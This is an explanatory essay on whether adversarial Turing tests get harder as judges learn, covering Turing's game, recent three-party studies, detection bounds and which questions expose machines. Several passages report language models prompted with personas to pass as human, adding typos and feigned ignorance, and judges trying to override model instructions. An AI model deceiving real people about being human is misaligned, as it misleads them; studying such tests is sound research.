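# Do adversarial Turing tests get harder to pass as judges learn which questions work?

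## What an adversarial Turing test is and what can make it harder

The Turing test is a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and then decides whether that partner is human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. Researchers and prize organisers have since run versions of the test, and some forecasters treat a pass as a milestone in machine intelligence.

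In an adversarial Turing test, the organisers tell the judges to ask the questions most likely to expose the machine. A judge who discovers that a certain question exposes chatbots will ask it again and may tell others. If this happens often enough, a machine that passed one year should fail a later year without having changed, and "passing the Turing test" would mean something different depending on the date. Whether the test gets harder in this way is hard to observe directly, because the machines keep changing too.

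### Turing's game and his forecast

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with a game played by three people. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another. The interrogator knows the two only as X and Y, and must work out which is the man by asking them written questions. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, although the man can claim to be truthful too. He then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part.

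A judge is any person or machine that asks the questions and gives the verdict. Many papers keep Turing's word "interrogator", but "judge" is plainer. The parties the judge questions are witnesses, a word Turing used in passing. Each game has human witnesses, machine witnesses or both.

Turing's sample questions included a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness in his example waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, though the correct total is 105721. Arithmetic ought to be the easiest way to catch a computer, but the slow, slightly wrong answer defeats it. Turing did not explore such moves and countermoves further. He wrote that he had no intention of investigating "the theory of the game", and assumed that a machine would do best by giving the answers a person would naturally give.

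Turing's criterion for success is whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" about the machine as about the man and the woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, therefore counts the man-woman game as part of the scoring protocol. If judges misidentify the man and the woman in 40% of games, a machine succeeds if they also go wrong about it in 40% of games. This partly corrects for the skill of the judges, because people who became better questioners in general would make fewer mistakes in both games. Knowledge about machines in particular would reduce mistakes only in the machine's game, which would make the test harder to pass.

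Elsewhere in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game well enough that "an average interrogator" would have at most a 70% chance of telling the parties apart correctly in five minutes. Later writers have often treated this forecast as a pass mark, although Turing did not offer it as one, and a judge who is right 70% of the time can still tell people from machines fairly well. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 30% of its judges, and Bawagan (2021), in the magazine *Physics World*, describes 30% as "the benchmark". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, denies that the program passed.

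### Two parties or three

Turing's 1950 game is a three-party test in which the judge talks to one human and one machine and must decide which is the human. In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single witness and says "human" or "machine". Turing also described two-party games. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, a weak chess player sits in one room and plays either another weak player or a "paper machine", a person following a written chess program by hand. The player may find it hard to tell which opponent he has. Turing said he had tried a version of this himself.

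A machine's pass rate is the share of games in which the judge takes it for the human. In a three-party test, blind guessing produces a pass rate of 50%, and the judge's accuracy is 100% minus the pass rate. A two-party test has no such fixed baseline, because a judge who says "human" to everybody gives the machine a 100% pass rate. The pass rate therefore means little without knowing how often the same judges accept real people as human.

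In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) give two reasons to expect the three-party form to be harder for the machine. The judge can compare the machine with an actual person instead of an imagined one, and knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human. In their earlier two-party study, judges took the language model GPT-4 for a human in 54% of games. In three-party tests that other researchers ran with older language models, judges picked out the machine more than 90% of the time. The models differed, so the contrast is only suggestive evidence that the three-party form is harder.

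### The judge Turing had in mind

The idea that a judge's knowledge could change the result predates Turing's 1950 paper. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, compares Turing's three versions of the game and quotes his 1948 report at length. Turing wrote there that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One man might consider an object intelligent and another might not, because "the second man would have found out the rules of its behaviour." The claim about learning judges rests on the same idea, though Turing was writing about attributing intelligence in general and had not yet extended his game from chess to conversation.

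In January 1952, BBC radio broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In the version of the test Turing described there, a jury replaces the single interrogator. The jury judges "quite a number of times", and sometimes the witness really is a man, which makes this a two-party test. Turing also said that the jury should not be expert about machines. Proudfoot similarly reads the "average" interrogator in Turing's 1950 version as excluding specialists in artificial intelligence.

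The ban on expert judges makes sense given the 1948 remark. If people stop seeing a machine as intelligent once they find out the rules of its behaviour, judges who already know the rules will be hard to impress. But excluding experts keeps the standard fixed only while the average person's knowledge of machines stays the same. A lay judge today, meaning one without special knowledge of AI, may well have spent many hours with chatbots. In 1952 nobody outside a few laboratories had comparable experience of any computer.

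How much this matters depends on what one takes the test to measure. On the common behaviourist reading, a machine that behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent, and a judge who learns gets better at detecting that behaviour. Proudfoot objects that the game records the judge's response, and that a fooled judge may merely be gullible. She reads Turing as treating intelligence much as some philosophers treat colour, for whom a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. On this account, a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average judge in a game with no restrictions on topic. As average judges learn, the same machine could meet this condition in one decade and fail it in the next. Proudfoot presents the condition as sufficient but not necessary, so a machine that failed it could still be intelligent. That seems acceptable for the philosophy, but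 awkward for anyone who wants to use the test to record progress over time.

### What makes a test adversarial

In the 1952 discussion, Turing said a judge could ask the machine "Anything", and compared the judge's questions with those in a law court, which are often not really questions. The machine could use all sorts of tricks. IEEE Spectrum reports that Turing now thought a machine would need "at least 100 years" to stand any chance with "no questions barred", in Newman's phrase. Two years earlier, he had predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. He may have had second thoughts, but he was also describing a harder test in 1952.

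In an adversarial Turing test, the organisers instruct the judges to look for questions that favour the human and expose the machine, much as a barrister cross-examines a witness who may be lying. In a casual test, the judge chats about everyday subjects such as work or the weekend, then decides from a general impression. Both are Turing tests, but the same machine could do well in one and badly in the other.

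Writers on the subject often use "adversarial" more broadly. Jones and Bergen call the Turing test in general "inherently flexible, interactive, and adversarial", since a judge is free to drill down on any weakness. The judge and the machine have opposed aims in every version, but that doesn't guarantee probing questions. Judges in their study were told only to work out which witness was a human and which an AI, with no advice about what to ask, and small talk was their most common approach. The narrower definition is more useful here because knowing which questions work can affect the result only if judges ask them.

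An adversarial test does not require expert judges, meaning people who know how current systems work and where they fail. A lay judge with a good list of questions can test a system rigorously, and an expert can fail to do so by spending the five minutes on small talk. What judges know is separate from what organisers tell them to do, although an organiser who wants a severe test will probably consider both.

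### A modern three-party test

The study by Jones and Bergen shows how such an experiment runs and how its score depends on who takes part. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates from the University of California San Diego, where they were both based, and then, as a replication, 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, either as judge or as human witness. The judge saw a split screen that looked like a messaging app, with a person on one side and a machine on the other, and wrote the first message to each. After five minutes, the judge named the human, rated their own confidence and gave a reason. The researchers delayed the machines' replies to imitate reading, thinking and typing. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages each.

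The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Two of the models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, were tested with two different prompts. One told them to convince the judge that they were human and gave them some background information. The other also told them what kind of person to pretend to be. ELIZA was included as a check on the judges. If judges can't tell two witnesses apart, each witness will win half the games, but the same will happen if the judges guess at random. A clear loss by ELIZA would rule out random guessing.

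| Machine witness | Pass rate, undergraduates | Pass rate, Prolific workers | Pass rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges in both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt over the real person significantly more often than chance. LLaMa-3.1 with the same prompt also beat chance among Prolific workers, but its result among undergraduates did not differ significantly from chance. ELIZA clearly lost to the real people in both groups. *PNAS* published the study in May 2026 with the same main figures, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports nearly 500 participants, including those in a further replication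 with 15-minute games.

The table also shows why Turing's forecast makes a poor pass mark. Judges were right in 77% of ELIZA's games, and Prolific workers were right in about 73% of theirs. A rule-based program written in the 1960s came within a few points of the 70% that Turing forecast for 2000. Yet ELIZA falls far short of passing by his actual criterion, or by the 50% that researchers now use for three-party tests.

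The difference between the two middle columns is more relevant to this question. Every machine did worse among the undergraduates, by 6 to 21 percentage points. With nearly the same prompt, LLaMa-3.1 with its persona would count as an even match among the undergraduates and a clear success in the other group. Jones and Bergen suggest that the undergraduates could draw on common ground, such as current slang or where to have lunch on campus. This would help judges choose questions and help their fellow students answer them. The experiment cannot separate these effects, because judges and human witnesses came from the same pool and the prompts gave slightly different background information for each group.

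### What "harder" has to mean

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test is "not a static evaluation", since a machine's success depends on people's changing ideas of both humans and machines. To make this claim falsifiable, it helps to write the pass rate as P(M, J, H, R), where M is the machine, J the judges, H the human witnesses and R the rules. The test has become harder between two dates if P is lower at the later date for a fixed machine, meaning one that is kept unchanged and tested again.

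Headline results almost never have this form. Researchers usually test the newest models they can get, so M changes along with everything else, and pass rates can rise even if judges improve every year, as long as the machines improve faster. Testing the same machine each time is also not enough to show that judges caused a change in pass rates. The San Diego researchers ran the undergraduate study before the Prolific study, and all six pass rates were higher in the second. Someone comparing the results by date might conclude that the test was getting easier, but the main change was in who took part.

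A machine that is kept fixed can become easier to identify because its knowledge goes out of date. Jones and Bergen gave their language models recent news because the models' training data ended some time before the experiment. If one of those models were tested again two years later with the same prompt, a judge could expose it by asking about last week. The pass rate would fall even though judges had learned nothing about machines. A fair comparison would need to update the news and change nothing else. The machine would then not be strictly fixed, but that seems a smaller problem than leaving the news out of date.

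Pass rates can also change by chance. LLaMa-3.1 with its persona played 247 games. With about 250 games at each of two dates and pass rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/250 + 0.25/250), or about 4.5 percentage points. A fall of less than roughly nine points could easily be luck, even before accounting for several games sharing the same judge. A study of this size could therefore miss slow learning by judges for some time.

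If a fixed machine's pass rate falls by more than chance would explain, the fall could have several causes. People often conflate three of them when they say the test is "getting harder".

An individual judge may learn by playing many games, finding out which verdicts were right, and gradually dropping the questions that didn't help. Researchers can look for this by comparing the same judges' accuracy from their first game to their last. Such learning need not make the test harder from one year to the next, because organisers who recruit new judges each time lose what the earlier judges learned unless somebody writes it down.

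Members of the public may learn how chatbots behave before they ever judge a Turing test, by using them at work, reading about their habits, or seeing transcripts of earlier games. This kind of learning would make Turing's average interrogator a standard that changes over time. Detecting it requires testing the same machine at each date with fresh lay judges recruited in the same way. Public knowledge can also mislead judges. Some took ELIZA for a person because it seemed too rude or too sarcastic for an AI. They had a fair idea of how a modern language model talks, but ELIZA is a different kind of program. Familiarity with machines could therefore raise the pass rate of one fixed machine while lowering that of another.

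Organisers can tighten the rules by allowing more time, bringing in experts, or requiring the machine to fool a larger share of the judges. The Loebner Prize, an annual competition for humanlike chatbots that began in Boston in 1991, at first limited conversation to party topics for a non-expert audience because the programs were weak. Bawagan says that organisers loosened the rules as the programs got better, but the first change she describes, requiring a program to fool more of the judges for longer, made them stricter. The organisers opened the contest to a public vote only later. A stricter rule makes the test harder immediately, even if the judges have not improved. If organisers raise only the share of judges a machine must fool, the share it does fool may not change.

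A change to the rules can also pass on judges' experience, as when an organiser gives each new judge a list of questions that worked last year. The list can lower a machine's pass rate only if it contains questions that people and that machine still answer differently.

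## How much a question can tell a judge

If thousands of people answered a question, and a machine answered it thousands of times, the frequencies of their different answers would approximate two probability distributions, one for people and one for the machine. In a game, the judge gets one answer from each witness and has to work out which distribution it came from, which is harder the more the two distributions overlap.

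### The distance between people's answers and the machine's

Statisticians often measure the overlap with the total variation distance, or TV. Write h for the distribution of people's answers and m for the machine's. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the definition as

TV(h, m) = max over E of |h(E) − m(E)|

where E is any set of possible answers, such as "everything shorter than five words", and h(E) is the share of people whose answer falls in that set. In words, TV is the biggest gap between people and machine that anyone could find by checking for one kind of answer. It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when people and the machine never give the same answer. If the possible answers are few enough to list, an equivalent formula adds up the differences answer by answer and halves the total:

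TV(h, m) = ½ Σ |h(a) − m(a)|

Suppose a judge asks what the witness had for breakfast. Among people, 50% name a food, 30% say they had nothing and 20% joke. The machine names a food 80% of the time, says it had nothing 5% of the time and jokes 15% of the time. These rates differ by 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05, and half the sum of the differences is 0.30. The best single check, whether the witness named a food, also gives 0.30.

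This distance applies only to one question, one machine and one population of human witnesses. Undergraduates' and pensioners' answers about breakfast may well differ by more than 0.30. The distance also doesn't reflect the judge's skill. A judge who wrongly believes that machines are more likely than humans to say they skip breakfast would do worse with this question than by guessing at random.

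### From one question to five

A judge can treat most clues as yes/no features. The witness either admits not knowing something, say, or doesn't. Let people show the feature with probability p and the machine with a lower probability q, so that TV is p − q. In a three-party test the judge puts the question to both witnesses and picks whichever one shows the feature. If both show it, or neither does, the judge tosses a coin. The human alone shows the feature with probability p(1 − q), and the two witnesses match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), so

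accuracy = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (p − q)/2

One question therefore lifts the judge above chance by half the gap between people and the machine.

A judge who asks several questions needs a rule for combining the answers. The simplest is to count how often each witness shows the human feature, pick the witness with the higher count, and toss a coin if they tie. No other rule does better if the questions are equally good and the answers are independent, meaning that for a given witness, one answer doesn't make another more or less likely.

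In this example with invented numbers, a judge begins with small talk. When asked about their weekend, 60% of people mention something that went wrong, and the machine does so in 55% of games. Five questions that separate people from the machine this well bring the judge's accuracy to about 56%. The judge then discovers that 90% of people admit ignorance when asked for an obscure fact, while the machine does so only half the time and otherwise supplies the answer. Five questions of this quality bring accuracy to about 92%, so the machine's pass rate drops from 44% to 8% even though the machine hasn't changed. Its developers then instruct it to admit ignorance more often, and it does so 85% of the time. Accuracy falls to about 58%, close to the 56% from small talk.

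| Question | People (p) | Machine (q) | Accuracy after one question | After five | Questions needed for about 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 0.60 | 0.55 | 52.5% | 56% | 400 |
| Obscure facts | 0.90 | 0.50 | 70% | 92% | 5 |
| Obscure facts, machine changed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 52.5% | 58% | 180 |
| Avoiding a slip no person makes | 1.00 | 0.95 | 52.5% | 61% | 37 |

The bottom row adds a machine that makes an inhuman slip in one answer out of twenty. Three of the four rows have the same gap of 0.05 and the same accuracy after one question, yet the number of questions needed for 92% ranges from 37 to 400, because the gap is easier to see where people are predictable. A witness who has nothing to complain about after the weekend could easily be human, but a single slip that no person would make shows that the witness is a machine. A judge should look first for questions with a large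 gap, but should also prefer those that nearly all people answer alike.

In a three-party test, a judge using the counting rule needs to know only that people show the feature more often than the machine does. In a two-party test, the judge must also know roughly how often a real person would show it, to set a cut-off. With five obscure questions and equal numbers of human and machine witnesses, the best cut-off is four admissions of ignorance, and accuracy is about 87%, compared with 92% in the three-party test. This fits Jones and Bergen's argument that the three-party test is harder for the machine because the judge can compare it with a real person.

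Against a judge who is 92% accurate, a machine still passes about one game in thirteen. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) makes the related point that a single failed test indicates nothing, and cites Turing's suggestion of using several interrogators and compiling statistics.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that the answers are independent. Suppose that 90% of people always admit ignorance, that the other 10% never do, and that the machine also adopts one of these behaviours at the start of each game and keeps to it. Later answers then add no information, and accuracy stays at 70% however many such questions the judge asks. Real conversations presumably fall between full independence and complete repetition. A judge can reduce the repetition by changing the subject, provided the new question is also a good one.

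### Whether a longer interview always exposes the machine

Researchers who work on detecting machine-written text have proved general limits that apply here, because a detector faces much the same task as a judge. The best-known limit comes from Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*. They express a detector's performance as its AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of machine texts the detector catches against the share of human texts it wrongly flags, for every possible setting of its threshold. The area has a more intuitive reading. Give the detector one machine text and one human text, and AUROC is the chance that it rates the machine text as the more machine-like of the two, counting a tie as half. That is exactly judge accuracy in a three-party test. For any detector,

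AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

With a distance of 0.2, no judge can be right more than 68% of the time, and 90% accuracy requires a distance of at least 0.55. The yes/no formula stays below this ceiling. At p = 0.90 and q = 0.50, for example, the distance is 0.4 and the ceiling is 82%, while the single yes/no question gives 70%. The ceiling is higher because it allows for answers that differ by degrees. With such answers, the judge can compare the witnesses when both show the feature, instead of guessing.

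Sadasivan and colleagues argue that better language models will imitate human text more closely, so TV will shrink and detection will become harder. There are far too many possible texts to compute TV directly, so they estimated it by sorting the vocabulary of word fragments into five groups and comparing the sequences of groups in web text with those in the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The estimated distance fell from the smallest version of GPT-2 to the largest for every sequence length they tried. This coarse grouping loses most of what a reader would notice, and the models are old, but the trend is in the expected direction.

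A reply came from the same department at the University of Maryland. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound and point out that TV in it refers to whatever the detector gets to see. A detector that sees n texts from the same source should use the distance between the two collections. For independent texts this distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, no matter how close the distributions of single texts are, as long as they are not identical. If δ is the distance for a single text and ε the AUROC one wants, the number of texts needed is of the order of

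n ≈ (1/δ²) · log(1/(1 − ε))

Halving the distance quadruples the number of texts needed, while raising the target from 90% to 99% only doubles it. One over the squared distance is a cautious estimate of that number. For a distance of 0.05 it gives 400, which happens to match the small-talk row of the table, but a detector needs far fewer texts when the difference consists of slips that no person makes.

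The two results are compatible when applied to an interview. The bound limits what a judge can learn from a given transcript, and the reply describes what happens as the transcript grows. If each answer differs from a person's by a fixed amount, however small, an ideal judge with unlimited time will expose the machine. In a five-minute interview, the bound matters more. The median game in the San Diego experiment contained eight messages, and no judge could ask 400 questions in that time. An extra ten minutes would add little for a judge who has only weak questions, and a judge with strong ones may hardly need it.

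Two of the theorem's conditions are hard to meet in conversation. It describes an ideal detector that compares the exact probability of each text under both distributions, which no human judge can do, and it assumes that the texts are independent. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a second version for texts that depend on each other, as sentences on one topic do. This version requires more texts, and the number grows with the strength of the dependence and the size of each dependent group. Detection remains possible, but ten questions about the same hobby may help a judge little more than two or three would.

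They also ran experiments on news articles and encyclopaedia passages, with GPT-2 writing the machine versions. When a simple classifier received two texts from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 73% to 97%. The theory predicts an improvement, but this one is suspiciously large. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed scores, a second independent and equally informative text would raise 73% to only about 81%. The way they built the pairs or trained on them probably also contributed.

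Both theorems treat the texts as fixed, as they are for a teacher checking a suspicious essay. A judge, however, decides what the witnesses will write about. A machine's answers can be very close to people's on one question and far from them on another, and the judge can look for questions of the second kind.

### Finding the questions that discriminate

Exam designers face a similar problem, because a good exam question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Test theorists call this property item discrimination. One simple index of it is the share of high scorers who answer the question correctly minus the share of low scorers who do. If we replace high scorers with people and low scorers with the machine, the index is p − q. A hard question isn't necessarily a good one, because a riddle that neither witness can solve has a discrimination of zero, like an exam question that everybody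 fails.

An exam designer can compute the index for every item from hundreds of completed papers, but a judge has to find good questions by trial and error. The judge tries a question on both witnesses, gives a verdict, finds out which witness was human, and keeps the question if the human showed the expected feature more often than the machine. The judge has to try new questions, because asking the same three in every game will never reveal a better one. The judge also needs to learn who was human after each game. Without that feedback, the judge can't tell a good question from a bad one, and may settle on a feature that machines show more often than humans.

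The speed of this search depends heavily on the size of the gap. Suppose a judge asks a question once in each game, learns the truth each time, and wants the observed gap to be two standard errors above zero before trusting it. With p = 0.90 and q = 0.50, that takes about nine games. With p = 0.60 and q = 0.55, it takes about 780. A participant in the San Diego experiment played eight rounds, so even the better of these two questions would have fallen just short of two standard errors. A judge can therefore learn about large differences fairly quickly from experience, but can learn hardly anything about small ones unless many judges pool their records. Trying many questions also carries a risk, because a useless one can look good by luck. If a judge tries twenty questions with no gap, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to favour the judge by more than two standard errors.

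A discriminating exam item also stays useful until it leaks, but a judge's best question loses its value as soon as developers change how the machine responds to it, as in the example where q rose from 0.50 to 0.85.

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) formalize the role of search in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*. In their version of the game, a language model talks to an unseen partner and must decide whether the partner is another copy of itself or a different model imitating it. An imitator may succeed by being indistinguishable to a particular judge. It may also meet a stronger condition, in which its output stays close to the original's in every possible context, so that no judge could do well. They see no good way to test the stronger condition, since the possible contexts are endless. Using a judge makes a test feasible because the judge picks the contexts,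 but a pass then holds only for the questions that judge asked.

In an extreme case from one of their proofs, an agent asks its partner for a password that all the agent's copies store. An imitator that doesn't know the password fails every time, even if it matches a real copy on every other question. If the imitator is allowed to question a copy beforehand, it can ask for the password and then pass every time.

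Mitropolsky and colleagues varied the number of turns for five pairs of models. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged Gemini 3.1 Pro's imitation of it, Claude's success rose from 40% with one turn to 90% with three or more. When Gemini judged Claude's imitation, its success rose from 20% to between 70% and 80% within three to five turns. But the small model Ministral 8B, as judge, accepted Gemini's imitation almost every time, however many turns it had. The extra turns presumably gave all three judges more evidence, but only the two strong models used it. The percentages don't carry over to people, because these were models imitating models. The researchers also started every game with a fresh judge, and they leave open whether a model would improve over repeated games.

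### Clues that judges leave unused

A judge can fail because the answers contain no clues or because the judge misses clues that are there. An ordinary Turing test gives the same verdict in both cases. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Beyond pass or fail*, which is relevant to how much judges could still learn.

The researchers used the Strange Stories test, a set of short narratives about deception, irony, persuasion or misunderstanding, each ending with a question about what a character is thinking or doing. People, GPT-4 and GPT-5 wrote answers to eight of the stories, and the researchers kept only answers that earned full marks, so that nobody could spot the machine by its mistakes. They then paired each machine answer with a human answer to the same story, which gave 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5.

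The judges were 3,824 native English speakers recruited through Prolific, 1,904 for the GPT-4 pairs and 1,920 for the GPT-5 pairs. Each judge read one story and one pair of answers, gave one verdict, rated their confidence and explained their choice in writing. Half had to identify the person's answer and half the machine's. GPT-4 also judged the GPT-4 pairs, and GPT-5 judged the GPT-5 pairs.

The researchers report performance as sensitivity, or d′, which measures how well a judge tells two sources apart, separately from any bias, such as a habit of choosing whichever answer came first. They took the rate at which judges said "first" when the target was first and the rate at which they said "first" when it was second, converted both to standard normal scores and subtracted. A d′ of 0 means judges performed at chance. To find out how much information the texts contained, they trained a logistic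 regression, a simple statistical classifier, to tell the two sources apart from 12 features such as length, typing errors, punctuation and redundancy.

| | GPT-4 answers | GPT-5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges picking the machine's answer (d′) | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| Human judges picking the person's answer (d′) | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| GPT judge of the same generation picking the machine's answer (d′) | 0.79 | 2.09 |
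| GPT judge of the same generation picking the person's answer (d′) | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 92.5% |

Human judges did much worse against GPT-5. In a three-party Turing test the judge has to name the human, so the relevant fall is from 1.10 to 0.27, which is barely above chance. The classifier's accuracy also fell, but only by about six points. So GPT-5's answers had become more like people's, but most of the clues were still there. The AUROC bound gives a rough idea of how much remained, since 92.5% accuracy on such pairs requires a total variation distance of at least about 0.6.

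GPT-5's results as a judge also support this. It scored about 2.0 on the answers that people could hardly tell apart. With only a few verdicts for each pair and an adjustment for perfect scores, even a judge that never erred would have scored about 2.6, so GPT-5 came fairly close to the maximum. Judging writing from its own generation of models may have helped, but familiarity can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 also judged answers from its own generation, and when it had to pick the person's answer, it was wrong more often than not. Length was a highly discriminating feature in that task, but GPT-4 treated longer answers as human when the longer ones were GPT-4's.

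These were written answers to set stories. The judges could not choose the question, ask a follow-up or change the subject, and nobody had told GPT-4 or GPT-5 to pass as a person. An interviewer might find questions that separate people from machines much better than these stories do. But a machine told to sound human might drop the punctuation habits and add a few typing errors, which would remove some of the clues the classifier relied on. The 92.5% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate for a live Turing test.

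The distinction between the information in the text and the information a judge extracts carries over more safely. The difference between the distributions of human and machine answers limits how accurate any judge can be, and practice can only bring a judge closer to that limit. Experience would not help if people and the machine answered every possible question with the same probabilities, or if judges already used all the information in the answers. Converted very roughly to percentages, the human d′ values correspond to about 73% correct against GPT-4 and 60% against GPT-5, averaged over the two tasks. The classifier was therefore more accurate than the human judges by about 25 points for GPT-4 and 32 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was harder to detect, but it may have left judges more room to improve.

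*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports a similar failure among news readers. Its 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgments and could not reliably tell articles by six language models from human-written ones. Such a null result alone can't show whether the articles lacked clues or the readers missed them, which is the question Zhao and colleagues needed the classifier to answer.

The classifier learned its weights from answers labelled with their true source, whereas each human judge gave one verdict and had no chance to practise. In that sense it resembles a judge who has completed the search. The researchers drew its 12 features from the judges' own explanations, so collectively people already had a decent list of things to look at. But they misjudged how much weight to give each one, and sometimes whether it suggested a human or a machine.

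Length is the clearest case. GPT-4 wrote longer answers than people did, and human judges correctly treated length as a sign of the machine. GPT-5's answers no longer stood out for their length and differed mainly in having denser punctuation and fewer typing errors, but judges still gave length substantial weight. Zhao and colleagues measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well the judges' use of features matched the features that actually separated human from machine answers. For people picking out the human answer, the match fell from 0.70 with GPT-4 to 0.35 with GPT-5. For GPT-5 as judge, it was 0.92. The researchers suggest that people were using rules of thumb suited to an earlier generation of models. If so, what people learn about one model can make them worse at recognizing the next.

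The results on chatbot use partly fit this explanation. The researchers compared people who used chatbots at least a few times a week with those who used them less. Against GPT-4, frequent users were no better at telling the machine's answers from a person's. Against GPT-5, they were better at picking out the machine's answer, and they relied on punctuation and typing errors instead of length. They were no better at picking out the person's answer, which is the task a Turing test sets. This difference is odd, because when two answers are on the screen, identifying one also identifies the other. Frequent users may also differ from others in age, education or interest in the subject, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would train judges and measure their performance before and after.

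A judge can be right without knowing why, so written explanations may not pass on what the judge has learned. In the GPT-4 comparison, human judges explained their choices fairly accurately, with a match of about 0.63 between the reasons they gave and the features that predicted their choices. The match was only about 0.30 for GPT-5, although it was much better than the human judges at judging its own generation's answers. GPT-5 cited greater detail, higher readability and a more analytical tone as signs of a machine, but its verdicts treated all three as signs of a person. New judges who followed its explanations would therefore be suspicious of detailed answers, which GPT-5 itself tended to judge human.

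## Which questions judges ask and which ones work

Since 2023, Jones and Bergen have run Turing tests and sorted the judges' questions into types. For each type, they worked out how often judges who used it reached the right verdict. The results give a rough idea of which types worked against the machines of the time and how often judges used them.

### Three years of questions in San Diego

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes a test run on a public website with players recruited through social media. Each judge talked to a single witness for up to five minutes. The machines were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with various prompts, plus ELIZA. In a sample of 783 games, judges' most common approaches were small talk (27%), tests of knowledge and reasoning (23%) and tests of situational awareness (17%), such as asking for the time or what was outside the window.

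Judges did best when they wrote in a language other than English, tested the witness's sense of humour or asked about human experiences. They did worst when they asked about opinions, daily activities or the weather. Jones and Bergen also count specialised knowledge among the most effective topics. Judges reasoned that a stranger was unlikely to share their unusual background or interests, so they were suspicious of a witness who seemed to. As with the obscure facts in the earlier example, these questions expose the machine because it knows too much.

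Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, repeated the two-party test with paid Prolific workers, who each played one game. Of the 402 judges, 36% made small talk, 25% asked social or emotional questions and 13% tested knowledge or reasoning. Judges who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time, those who asked about logic or maths 78%, and those who asked about human experiences 75%. The pass rates of the four kinds of witness imply that judges overall were right about 60% of the time.

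In the 2025 three-party study, judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They were most accurate when they used one of two rarer approaches: typing something odd to see how the witnesses would react, or trying to override the model's instructions, for instance by telling it to ignore them. Questions about human experience, which had worked well in both earlier studies, were among the least useful.

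| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Two-party | Two-party | Three-party |
| Judges | Volunteers from social media | Prolific workers | Undergraduates and Prolific workers |
| Small talk | 27% | 36% | 61% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Approaches with the highest accuracy | Another language, humour, human experience | Accusations, logic and maths, human experience | Odd remarks, attempts to override instructions |

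The growth of small talk doesn't necessarily mean that judges were trying less hard. A judge in a three-party test holds two conversations at once, so every type of question has more chances to appear in a game. People who follow a link to a Turing test website are also likely to be more curious about AI than people who take part for money or course credit, and may ask trickier questions. Still, no more than half of judges in any of the three years used the approaches associated with the highest accuracy.

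The type of question also doesn't fully explain a verdict, because a judge can ask about one thing and decide on another. Many judges evidently asked about somebody's day but based their verdict on how the reply was written. In 2024, 43% of the reasons judges gave for their verdicts concerned linguistic style, such as spelling, grammar and tone, while only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning.

This habit was already misleading judges in 2023. They often cited an informal tone when they mistook a machine for a human, but rarely when they correctly recognised a real person. They often mentioned a plausible backstory for real people but seldom for machines. The content of the answers was therefore a better sign of humanity than a casual style.

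Judges still relied on style. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the journal version of the 2025 study, present the test partly as a way to learn which cues people use to tell humans from machines. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that judges in that study tended to choose witnesses who made small typing errors, didn't know something or answered directly without sounding too formal, all of which a language model can be prompted to do.

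### Why the accuracy figures are hard to interpret

Accusing the witness probably does little to expose anyone, although it seems to be the best question in the 2024 data. A judge who has already noticed something strange makes the accusation, then gives a verdict that was likely to be right anyway. Jones and Bergen point this out in both of the earlier papers, and in 2024 they describe their strategy data as "purely correlational".

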